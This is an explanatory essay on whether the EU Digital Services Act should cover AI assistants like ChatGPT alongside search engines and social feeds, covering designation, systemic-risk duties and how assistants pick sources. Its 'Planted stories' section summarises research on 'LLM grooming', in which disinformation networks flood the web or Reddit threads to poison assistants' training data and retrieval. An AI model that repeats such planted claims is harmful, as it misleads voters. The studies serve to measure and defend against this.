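# Regulating AI answers together with search engines and social platforms

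## Feeds, search results, AI answers and the European rules for very large services

People in Europe now look for information mainly in social media feeds, search engine results and conversations with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, was designed with feeds and search engines in mind. It regulates online services that carry, store or help people find other people's information, and places its heaviest duties on the largest of them. AI assistants are slightly different because they write the text that users read. Regulators therefore have to decide whether the duties for feeds and search engines should also cover assistants, or whether assistants need their own rules.

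The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", placing it in the DSA's strictest tier (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, so there is little evidence yet of how it will comply.

### One question in three channels

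Suppose that a voter, two weeks before a national election, wants to know: "Which parties want to cut fuel tax?"

In a social feed, the voter usually does not ask the question. The platform instead uses a record of the accounts they follow, the videos they watched to the end and the posts they liked or skipped, and often their age and rough location. Its recommender system, which automatically suggests or ranks information for a user, gathers candidate posts from those accounts and from strangers. It estimates how likely the user is to watch, like or answer each post, and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Moderation software removes or demotes posts that break the platform's rules, and an advertising system fills some of the slots. The voter might then see a party leader's clip from a petrol station, a cousin's complaint about prices, a cooking video and a car advertisement. Other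 people made all of these items. The voter may learn which parties want the cut, but may never see a party whose clips few people watch.

To use a search engine, the voter has to enter a question, but a few words are enough. The search engine's software has already visited and indexed a very large number of web pages. It matches the voter's words against the index, ranks the matching pages by estimated relevance and quality, and adds advertisements that companies have paid to show for those words. The voter's language, location and earlier searches can change the order. The voter sees titles, short extracts and links to pages such as a party manifesto, a newspaper's comparison of the parties, or an article from a motorists' association, and can see who published each page before choosing what to open. Google also shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by its AI, above the links.

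An AI assistant takes in the whole question, any context the voter adds ("I live in the countryside and drive to work") and the earlier conversation. Its language model, software that learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next, produces a reply piece by piece. Sometimes the reply draws only on the model's training, which may predate the current manifestos. At other times the assistant turns the question into search queries, retrieves web pages and writes a reply from selected passages, usually with links. Both happen in the same text box, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's chat interface does not necessarily search the web. Either way, the voter sees a few finished sentences, for example that two parties want a cut, a third would extend an existing discount and the governing party is against.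 An AI answer is text that an AI system writes in reply to a question, with or without a live web search.

The voter can end up misinformed through any of the three channels. A list of links shows that there is more to read, but an AI answer that leaves out a small party looks complete, and the voter would have to check another source to notice the gap. Only the assistant allows follow-up questions, though, so a suspicious voter can ask it about the missing party directly.

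### What every online service must do

The DSA covers only search engines and "intermediary services", which transmit or store information that their users provide. A social platform counts as a hosting service that also spreads what it stores to the public. The European Union defined a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format".

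Some duties apply to every intermediary. A provider must publish a contact point for authorities and another for users, and the user contact point may not rely on automated tools alone. Its terms of use must explain in plain language what it restricts and how, including any moderation decisions made by algorithms. A provider without an establishment in the EU must appoint a legal representative there. Providers must also publish yearly reports on their content moderation.

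The European Commission's plain-language guide, *The Digital Services Act*, lists further duties that platforms owe their users. Platforms must provide an easy way to report illegal content, give users an explanation when they remove a post, let users appeal, label advertisements clearly and not show targeted advertisements to children. However, under hosting protection, a service is not liable for illegal content that its users store unless it knows of the content and fails to act quickly. Governments also may not require a provider to monitor everything that passes through its service.

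### The tier for very large services

A further set of duties applies only to services that average at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Lawmakers imposed these duties because of the services' reach. In *Recital 75* of the preamble, published by the compliance firm Prighter, they cite the influence of very large platforms on public debate and on how people obtain information, and search engines' "critical role in locating and making information retrievable online".

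The rules count users differently for platforms and search engines. Anyone who sees content on a platform is an active user of it, so the voter becomes one by scrolling. An active user of a search engine must have submitted a query and seen the results. Providers report their own figures, and the Commission then puts a service in the top tier through a formal decision called a designation. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. They end if the Commission withdraws the designation, which it must do when a service stays under the threshold for a full year. It did this with the adult site Stripchat in May 2025.

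By 6 November 2026 the European Commission's list of designated services had 28 entries. Most are platforms, including YouTube with 416.6 million monthly EU users and TikTok with 135.9 million. Three are search engines: Google Search (364 million), ChatGPT (159.1 million) and Microsoft's Bing (119 million). The list also includes online shops, app stores and Wikipedia, so the listed services already have very little in common apart from their size. The DSA's lawmakers wrote one set of duties for a mixed group and left each provider to work out what they mean for its own product.

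At the centre of the tier is the idea of systemic risk: a risk to society that arises from how a very large service is designed, works or is used. Article 34 of the DSA puts these risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content through the service;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, data protection, freedom of expression and information (including media pluralism), non-discrimination, the rights of the child and consumer protection;
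- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

The fuel-tax question belongs mainly to the third group, but the provider has to examine the service as a whole. *Systemic risk*, an explainer from the marketing trade publication PPC Land, describes a duty that attaches to "the machinery, not to individual posts". One false post saying that a party wants to double fuel tax is a matter for moderation, while a ranking system that regularly pushes such posts to millions of people in the week before a vote is a systemic risk. The equivalent for an assistant would be a model that repeatedly gets small parties' positions wrong, or does so mostly in one language. Providers must take regional and linguistic differences into account. They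 must also examine deliberate manipulation of the service and how their recommender systems, moderation, terms of use, advertising and data practices affect each risk.

| Extra duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them |
| Mitigation (Article 35) | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds |
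| Independent audit (Article 37) | Pay an outside firm to check its compliance at least once a year |
| Option without profiling (Article 38) | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| Advertisement archive (Article 39) | Publish a searchable record of each advertisement until a year after it last ran |
| Data access (Article 40) | Give data to regulators and, on an authority's request, to vetted researchers |

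Profiling is the automated use of personal data to judge or predict things about a person, such as their interests. Vetted researchers are academics and others at research organisations who are independent of commercial interests and approved by a national authority to receive non-public data for a specific project.

Some rows in the table apply only to certain products. The duty to offer an option without profiling applies only if the service has a recommender system. The September 2022 text of Article 38 named only platforms, while the wording in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* adds very large search engines. The archive duty applies to services that show advertisements, and ChatGPT has only just become one. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI began showing sponsored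 placements to European users of its Free and Go plans in August 2026, the month of the designation.

The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes how the Commission shares enforcement with a Digital Services Coordinator in each member state. The coordinator for ChatGPT is Ireland's media regulator. The Commission can fine a very large service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules, and up to 1% for supplying false or misleading information. If a provider ignores a decision, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

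The Commission has used the power to fine three times so far: €120 million against X in December 2025, €200 million against the shopping platform Temu in May 2026 and €550 million against AliExpress in July 2026. Temu's case is the most relevant to AI assistants, because the Commission punished a failure to properly assess systemic risks, specifically those from illegal products. The fine came about two years after Temu's designation. No search engine has faced a comparable case. The Commission's list shows requests for information to Google Search and Bing, but no formal proceedings against either. OpenAI is therefore entering a category that has no enforcement decision yet from which to judge what counts as an adequate risk assessment.

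### The AI Act, and three ways to combine the rules

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a second EU law that bears on assistants. It regulates AI products and the models inside them, and its duties do not depend on whether a service carries other people's information or has 45 million users. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, requires providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and contains separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power ChatGPT. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (2026), a law journal article, covers both the AI Act and the DSA, which use the phrase "systemic risk" differently. The AI Act uses it for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, while the DSA uses it for risk from a very large service, whatever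 technology the service runs on.

With two laws available, there are three ways to arrange the duties.

A *joint regime* applies one set of systemic-risk duties to feeds, search engines and AI assistants. In the case of the fuel-tax voter, TikTok, Google and OpenAI would all have to examine whether the way they select and present political information damages the election. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, supports this approach by arguing that the Commission should treat chatbots that synthesise answers as search engines under the DSA.

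A *separate regime* has rules that apply only to AI models or assistants. A regulator could then require things that make little sense for a feed, such as testing how often a model misstates a party's tax policy. But Google could offer much the same written summary of the parties' positions on its search page or in Gemini, its assistant, and its duties would differ depending on which it chose. This encourages regulatory arbitrage, in which a company gets lighter duties by offering a similar function in a differently classified product.

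In a *layered regime*, AI rules apply to the model and platform rules apply to the service that runs on it. The Commission hinted at this approach in October 2025. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models could come under the DSA if a company integrated them into an already designated service.

On paper, the EU already has the third arrangement, since the AI Act covers OpenAI's models and the DSA covers ChatGPT as a service. Under a joint regime, the EU would rely on the DSA's duties alone to regulate AI answers, including those that involve no web search. A separate regime would remove assistants from the DSA a few months after the first one came under it.

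## Whether the three channels form one recommendation system

A joint regime makes most sense if feeds, search engines and AI assistants do the same job. In all three, software picks what a person sees from far more material than anyone could read. Vermeulen and Lemoine connect this to Recital 84 of the DSA, which names algorithmic amplification and curation as a driver of systemic risk. In their view, ChatGPT curates when it selects, ranks and cites sources.

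Supporters of a joint regime can also argue that search engines, social platforms and AI assistants form one connected system. Assistants draw on news sites and social posts, AI summaries keep readers away from the pages they summarise, and a false story on an obscure website can reappear in an AI answer. If the channels are connected, a regulator who supervised only one would miss the causes of problems that begin in another. This argument needs different evidence from the claim that the channels do the same job, since they could do the same job without being connected.

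### How an assistant makes an answer

Researchers have recently observed much of what happens between a question and ChatGPT's answer. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the event data that ChatGPT's website sends while it prepares a reply. They asked two versions of ChatGPT 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each, and asked two other versions smaller sets of questions. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to commercial questions, mostly about home internet in the United States. They then asked ChatGPT and Gemini the questions again through their developer interfaces, which show the searches. Neither study covered elections, and Chen and Koudas used small models, so the exact percentages may not hold for the fuel-tax question.

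The assistant first chooses whether to search. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT searches automatically when a question might benefit from information on the web, and users can also tell it to search. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that 46% of queries used search in 2025. For the voter asking about fuel tax, this choice can determine whether the answer reflects the current manifestos.

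When ChatGPT searches, it rewrites the question into one or more queries and sends them to outside search providers. It may add the user's rough location and, if the user has switched on "Memory", details from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants and ChatGPT searches for vegan restaurants in that city. Similarly, if a voter once mentioned a long drive to work, ChatGPT might search for information about rural motorists. Jiang and colleagues found that, in runs where they could see the queries, the fast "Instant" modes of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 never searched for the user's exact words. When the question was in Chinese, more than two-thirds of these runs used only English queries. Chen and Koudas found that 28% of ChatGPT's queries included a brand the user had not mentioned.

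The searches return many more pages than the answer cites. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the Instant modes retrieved an average of 19 to 39 main pages per answer, and a slower "Thinking" mode retrieved 74 after running about 12 queries. The answers cited between six and eight pages. ChatGPT mostly follows its own ranking when choosing which pages to cite. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, it cited 44% of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th.

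Part of this effect comes from the order of the pages alone. Chen and Koudas gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model cited sources about equally often in every position. If ChatGPT handles party manifestos the same way, a party's chance of being cited would depend partly on where its page falls in a list that the voter never sees.

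The assistant then writes the answer, choosing the facts, their order and the wording. Chen and Koudas tested how much names alone affect these choices. They gave the models product descriptions with brand names assigned at random and told them the names carried no information. ChatGPT's model still put the same description in its top three 80% of the time under one name and 39% of the time under another. Nobody has shown that the names of political parties have a similar effect, but the result gives regulators a reason to test for it.

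Finally, the assistant attaches links, which may appear in the text or behind a "Sources" button that opens a list of cited pages and other relevant links.

| Step in an AI answer | Nearest step in a feed | Nearest step in a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | None: a feed always draws on existing posts | None: the engine always consults its index |
| Rewrite the question | The platform's record of the user replaces the question | The engine interprets the user's words |
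| Retrieve pages | Gather posts from followed accounts and strangers | Match the query against the index |
| Select pages | Rank posts by predicted engagement | Rank pages by relevance and quality |
| Write the answer | None | Show titles and extracts |
| Attach links | Show each post with its author | Show each result with its publisher |

Search engines and social feeds retrieve and select content much as an AI assistant does. An assistant that searches the web is more like a search engine than a feed, because it starts from a question and ranks pages mainly by how well they match it, whereas a feed estimates what will hold the user's attention. The assistant's choice of pages is a form of curation, whether or not it meets the DSA's legal definition of a recommender system. The assistant is less like either of them when it writes its answer, because it produces its own text, while a feed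 or a list of links shows the reader other people's words.

### Different pages, often from the same websites

If AI assistants only repackaged Google's results, supervising Google Search would cover most of the risk from their choice of sources. Several studies have therefore measured how much the assistants' sources overlap with Google's, and the results depend on whether they counted pages or websites.

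*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results with Google's own AI Overviews. Each list had about nine sources, but on average only 18% of all the sources in the two lists appeared in both. Two runs of the same service differed much less, so chance does not explain the gap. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites that each system cited most often across all its queries. By the same kind of measure, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68%, while OpenAI's search overlapped with each of them by only about a quarter.

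The results for ChatGPT show the same difference between pages and websites. Chen and Koudas looked up ChatGPT's own search queries on Google and found that 97% of the pages it had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results. The websites that published those pages appeared in those results about half the time. Jiang and colleagues tried to predict ChatGPT's citations by combining Google's results with those from OpenAI's developer interface. The combined results contained only about a quarter of the pages ChatGPT cited, but about half of the websites.

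The low overlap counts against treating the three channels as one connected system, since a regulator who knows how Google ranks party manifestos still does not know which ones ChatGPT will cite. The low overlap also strengthens the case for putting assistants under systemic-risk duties, because they separately select which publishers people see.

It is less clear whether that choice is better or worse than Google's. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical questions and found that AI Overviews cited 44% of the top five ordinary results. AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary results did, and academic and government health services less often. But *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which analysed 7,583 summaries, found that the websites they cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. Differences in the subjects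 of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. Evidence about health advice is also a poor guide to how well an assistant chooses sources for political questions.

Social platforms supply some of the sources for AI answers, but mostly for Google's. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five websites cited most in the same 7,583 AI Overviews, and together received about one citation in eight. On the home-internet questions that Chen and Koudas collected, 13% of Gemini's citations went to the discussion site Reddit. By contrast, *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) checked 4,932 citations by two OpenAI models and found that only 18 (0.4%) led to Reddit.

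Citation counts may understate the connection between AI answers and social media. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads but rarely cited them, and that a thread's odds of being cited were about 0.3 times those of other pages at the same rank. An uncited thread could still affect the wording of an answer, so a voter might read a summary of motorists' complaints on Reddit without learning the source. Neither study measured how often this happens.

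### Lost clicks

The connection between AI answers and search is easiest to see on Google, where an AI summary, called an AI Overview, competes for attention with the links on the same page. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, studied the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of the panel's 68,879 different searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% without.

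These figures do not prove that the summary caused the difference. Google shows summaries more often for longer queries and for questions, and people may be less likely to click after such searches anyway. The difference remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for each query's features and each person's habits. But they collected the result pages in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen a different page from the one in the data.

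A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, with about 1,000 users over two weeks, provides stronger causal evidence. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by about 40% and did not measurably improve how users rated the search or how easily they found information. When the researchers later checked what people did after clicking, they found no measurable difference in time on site, quick exits or returns to search between clicks with and without a summary, according to *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026). This suggests that publishers are losing ordinary readers as well as people who would have left at once. A second experiment, by Wang, Gleason and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about lost referrals and user experience, according to *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026).

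The loss varies by website. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a University of Washington study, put the fall in Wikipedia's search traffic at only about 5%, and Google disputes the measure it used (Southern, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, 2026). The study contrasts this with research that found a positive effect on Reddit activity, perhaps because AI Overviews treat Reddit differently. Another website withdrew from Google's AI features to test their effect and estimated that they had supplied 21% of its clicks from Google (Southern, *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, 2026). That is only one site, but it shows that summaries send some visitors to websites as well as taking them away.

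Publishers report much larger losses. Abu-Fadel (2026) writes in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* that DMG Media, owner of the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025. That figure is the company's worst case, and the company has an interest in persuading the regulator, so the experiments are a better guide to the typical effect.

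Lost clicks matter for a joint regime because AI answers depend on the articles that publishers pay for. If a newspaper loses the readers who would have opened its comparison of party policies, it has less reason to write the next one, and later AI answers will have less to draw on. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) warns of this effect but also calls for more causal research on whether AI search displaces publishers' traffic. The experiments point to a strong link between AI summaries and search results but provide no comparable evidence about feeds.

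### Planted stories

Someone who wants to mislead voters through a feed can run fake accounts or buy advertisements. To mislead them through an assistant, the same person can publish web pages, hoping that the assistant will retrieve them or developers will train models on them. Flooding the web for this purpose is known as "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind the assistants.

Concern about the tactic grew after French officials exposed a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites in February 2024. According to later investigations described in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the group, also called the Pravda network, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, so the investigators concluded that the network's main aim was apparently to get into AI training data. In 2025, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the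 network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

Later work using other questions found lower rates. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, according to the Australian university UTS (2025). The researchers attribute these cases mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only misleading pages.

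Thirteen prompts are too few to settle the matter. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the propaganda, and the rate was lower for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also challenged it. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that planted content has thoroughly corrupted assistants, at least on a war that reliable news organisations cover heavily.

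Results appear much worse on subjects with little coverage. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each. The group chose subjects that mainstream media had barely covered, so the figure is a poor guide to the average answer. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. Of 3,000 answers, about one in six supported or strengthened the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

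A small party's fuel-tax policy could easily get little coverage. If no newspaper has written about it, a fake local news site claiming that the party would double the tax may be the only page that matches the assistant's search. GDI notes that search engines have always had the same weakness. However, someone reading a list of links would at least see the site's unfamiliar name next to the claim.

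The language of a question, as well as its subject, can affect which sources an AI service cites. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI services during the 2026 Latvian election. The services cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English answers and 4.0% of Latvian answers. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. The share of answers citing such sources did not rise before the vote, and the sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The researchers therefore attribute the citations more to how assistants retrieve sources than to any coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified state-owned sources as such.

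Planted posts on social platforms could also reach AI answers. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined three research systems that search the web and write reports. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses they retrieved came from sites where users post the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. An attacker could therefore reach readers through a discussion thread without building a fake news site. Reddit is also in the DSA's strictest tier, so a joint regime would let the Commission examine both the posts and the AI answers that draw on them. The size of the risk is uncertain, because most people use other assistants and OpenAI's models have cited Reddit very rarely.

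### Differences that change the risk

A search engine offers a list, while an assistant usually gives a single answer. This difference does not undermine the case for regulating them together, because both select information, but it makes each of the assistant's selections matter more. *The Rise of AI Search* describes experiments in which people who used a language model asked for and read a narrower range of views than people who used ordinary search results. In another large experiment, links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented. Pew found that people rarely open the cited sources, so the links may reassure readers more often than they help them check the answer.

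Mistakes in AI answers are also harder to notice because the answers are private. Anyone who sees a misleading post about fuel tax can reply to it or report it, and a journalist can write about it. An AI answer appears only in the voter's own conversation, so a mistake can reach many people without anyone noticing the pattern. A regulator would need a large sample of answers to know what voters typically see, because the same question can produce answers that cite different sources. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%.

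### Differences that weaken the claim

Users of an assistant have no followers in the conversation and cannot push an answer up other people's feeds. Much of the risk from social platforms comes from this kind of spread, in which a few accounts share a post, the ranking system detects the interest and the post reaches millions. Recital 84 mentions both amplification and curation, but only curation clearly describes an assistant. Lorente and Gardhouse point out that ChatGPT also has "custom GPTs", versions of the assistant that users can set up themselves, which they consider closer to a platform, but the ordinary fuel-tax conversation involves nothing similar.

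An assistant can still have a large effect by giving the same answer many times. Chen and Koudas compared pairs of brands across repeated answers to the same question and found that the same brand came first in 78% to 81% of cases, even though the sources changed. If a model leaves out the same small political party just as regularly, the omission could reach many voters without anyone sharing it. A duty to look for repeated patterns in the answers would address this, but rules about fake accounts or viral posts would not.

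A more serious problem for the claim is that the AI service writes the text itself. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) explains that ordinary content exists independently and a platform can take it down, whereas a provider has to prevent or redirect a harmful AI answer as it is generated. TikTok can remove a false clip about fuel tax or show it to fewer people. For a false answer, OpenAI would have to change the model's training, its instructions, its choice of sources or the filters that check its answers. A joint regime could require both companies to assess the risk to an election, but it could not expect the same remedies from them. Çetin and colleagues favour combining the AI Act's checks before release with continuing oversight like the DSA's, whatever product the AI search appears in.

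The comparison is weakest when the assistant does not search. Lorente and Gardhouse defend it by arguing that the model stores information from much of the internet during training, that this information works somewhat like an index, and that the user gets an answer to the same question. This is a reasonable argument about what people use the service for, but it is much less convincing as a description of how the service works, because an assistant answering from memory does not choose among pages. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that nobody can trace such knowledge to specific sources. If the model has learned an outdated fuel-tax policy, the provider has no page to remove or move down the list.

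A regulator would find it hard to solve this by covering only the answers that involve a search, because those are hard to separate from the answers that don't. In the answers that Chen and Koudas collected, 46% of the brands that ChatGPT brought up unprompted had no support from any cited page that named them. Some of the content came from the model's training even with web search switched on. An answer about fuel tax could likewise take one party's position from its current manifesto and another's from memory, and state both in the same paragraph with equal confidence. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest covering both kinds of answer by treating ChatGPT's chat function as a "related system" of the designated service, so that OpenAI would have to include it in its risk assessment.

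## How an AI assistant enters the strictest tier

The Commission can put a service in the DSA's strictest tier only if some or all of the service meets the law's definition of an online platform or an online search engine, and that part has at least 45 million monthly users. Counting only that part's users makes little difference to Google Search, because almost everyone who opens it searches for something. ChatGPT, however, searches for some answers and writes others without searching. Lawyers disagree about whether the definition covers both kinds of answer, one or neither.

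### The definition of a search engine

Parts of the DSA's definition of a search engine, in Article 3(j), are easy to apply to ChatGPT. Users must be able to search on any subject with "a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". A voter does this by typing or saying "Which parties want to cut fuel tax?"

The searches must also cover "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT's live searches broadly do. Publishers can keep their sites out of the results, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the words "in principle" allow such gaps. They point out that Google, which everyone accepts is a search engine, indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

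An answer from memory is harder to fit under this phrase, because ChatGPT consults no website while writing it. Lorente and Gardhouse rely on the similarity between a trained model and an index. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, a German expert comment on the designation, instead points out that chatbot developers comb the web at various stages of development and work what they find into the answers. Mast thinks it fair to call ChatGPT a kind of search engine to that extent. Google also visits pages long before anyone asks a question, so the delay alone does not refute this argument. But Google keeps a record of each page and searches those records when the voter's question arrives. A trained model has no such records, so it is hard to call its answer the result of a search.

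Finally, a search engine must return results "in any format" that contains information about what the user asked for. This wording helps the Commission most. On Verfassungsblog, Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argue that it means results don't need links, so a written summary of the parties' fuel-tax policies is as much a result as a list of manifestos. An answer from memory would also meet this part of the definition.

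The AI Act supports the same reading for answers that involve a search. Recital 119 in its preamble describes a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single output. Lorente and Gardhouse take this as a sign that lawmakers wanted the DSA's idea of a search engine to keep up with technology. But the recital mentions only chatbots that search, so it gives little support to the argument about memory.

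Schaal and colleagues also argue more broadly that, because the DSA exists to control risks to society, regulators should look at what a service does for its users and ignore how it works inside. They cite the December 2025 decision against X, in which the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider". That precedent offers only modest support, because it concerned who was responsible for a service, not the meaning of "search engine". They also treat the harm to publishers as evidence about how to read the definition. This goes too far, because a newspaper can also damage an election or a competitor, and the DSA does not cover its articles. The risks are a good reason to read an ambiguous phrase broadly, but a service must still meet the definition.

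The Commission has used a similar test under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the market power of the largest technology companies. According to Search Engine Journal, it decided in July 2026 that chatbots with search functions can qualify for Google's search data if they meet that law's definition of a search engine.

### Whether a service that writes can be an intermediary

The most serious difficulty comes from the definition's opening words, "an intermediary service". The DSA recognises three kinds of intermediary: services that only carry information, such as internet access providers; caching services, which keep temporary copies to speed up delivery; and hosting services, which store information that users provide. Lawmakers called search engines intermediaries without placing them in any of the three groups. Lorente and Gardhouse report that the Council, which represents the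 member states, had wanted to list search engines by name and give them the liability protection of caching services, but the final law left this out.

Even Google Search fits the scheme awkwardly. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines are hosting services because they store people's queries and search histories to personalise results, and people implicitly ask for this storage by using them. This gives search engines a place in the scheme, but the stored information is the voter's question, while the risk to the election comes from the results.

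Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024, that AI models don't count as hosting services. As Lorente and Gardhouse recount the argument, users request information through a prompt but hardly provide any, since the model produces the text. Hacker and colleagues relied on a 2011 judgment in which the EU's highest court held that a host can lose its status by giving up its neutral position, for example by promoting its users' content. A company whose model writes the content intervenes more than a host that promotes it.

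Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo raised the same objection in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). They argue that EU law treats intermediaries leniently because they have no editorial control over what others publish, and that a service that creates its own text looks more like a publisher. They still want the DSA, or rules modelled on it, to cover generative AI. They think it would be paradoxical for the law to cover the chatbot Grok because X has built it into a social network, but not a standalone chatbot. They would also offer AI companies the DSA's lenient liability rules in return for accepting its risk duties. Their argument is mainly about what the law should do, and they concede that the present text is a poor fit.

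The objection has less force when ChatGPT searches. If the voter receives three parties' positions, each taken from a cited manifesto, the information comes from the parties and OpenAI's model has condensed it. If the model then judges, in the same answer, which plan is fairest to rural drivers, the company is much closer to being a publisher. After the designation, Bassini wrote in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* of a fine line between compiling other people's content and editorial work.

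### Search engine, platform or both

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. According to the DSA's preamble, a platform must make its users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Ordinary prompts don't meet this test because they stay private. Users can create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link can open it, but ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations.

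Custom GPTs, which paying users set up with their own instructions and files, come much closer. Their makers can list them publicly for any registered user to find and open, which is similar to posting on a platform. A campaign group could publish a "fuel tax adviser" loaded with its own leaflets, and voters could use it without knowing who wrote the instructions.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many people use custom GPTs, so the Commission has no figure for the platform side of ChatGPT to compare with the 45 million threshold. Lorente and Gardhouse avoid this problem by arguing that once ChatGPT crosses the threshold, OpenAI should assess the risks from both sides of the product.

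The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) warns that the platform label would have suggested that the model's text is other people's content, and so shielded OpenAI from liability. That danger is real if the label covers the whole product. A narrower label for custom GPTs would protect only what their makers upload, because hosting protection applies to information that users provide. The article also reports the view of João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, that ChatGPT is at once a search engine, a platform and something like a publisher of its own content, and the DSA has no category for the last of these.

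### The Commission's decision

The Commission took almost a year to decide whether to place OpenAI's search service in the strictest tier. OpenAI reported 120.4 million monthly search users in October 2025, and Agence Europe reported that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. According to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), officials were still working on the assessment in April.

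The European Commission explained its decision of 31 August in two sentences of a press release. It said that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine under the DSA". By "hybrid", the Commission means a mixture of conversation and search. Lorente and Gardhouse use the word for a mixture of search engine and platform, which the Commission did not adopt. In the same press release, the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms because they let users spread other people's content to the public, but it did not mention custom GPTs.

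The press release also does not address the objection that a service which writes its own text is not an intermediary. Two days later, Mast noted that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself. Mast considers the classification defensible because the law allows results in any format and many people use chatbots as search engines. However, Mast reads the word "hybrid" as a sign that the Commission found the case difficult.

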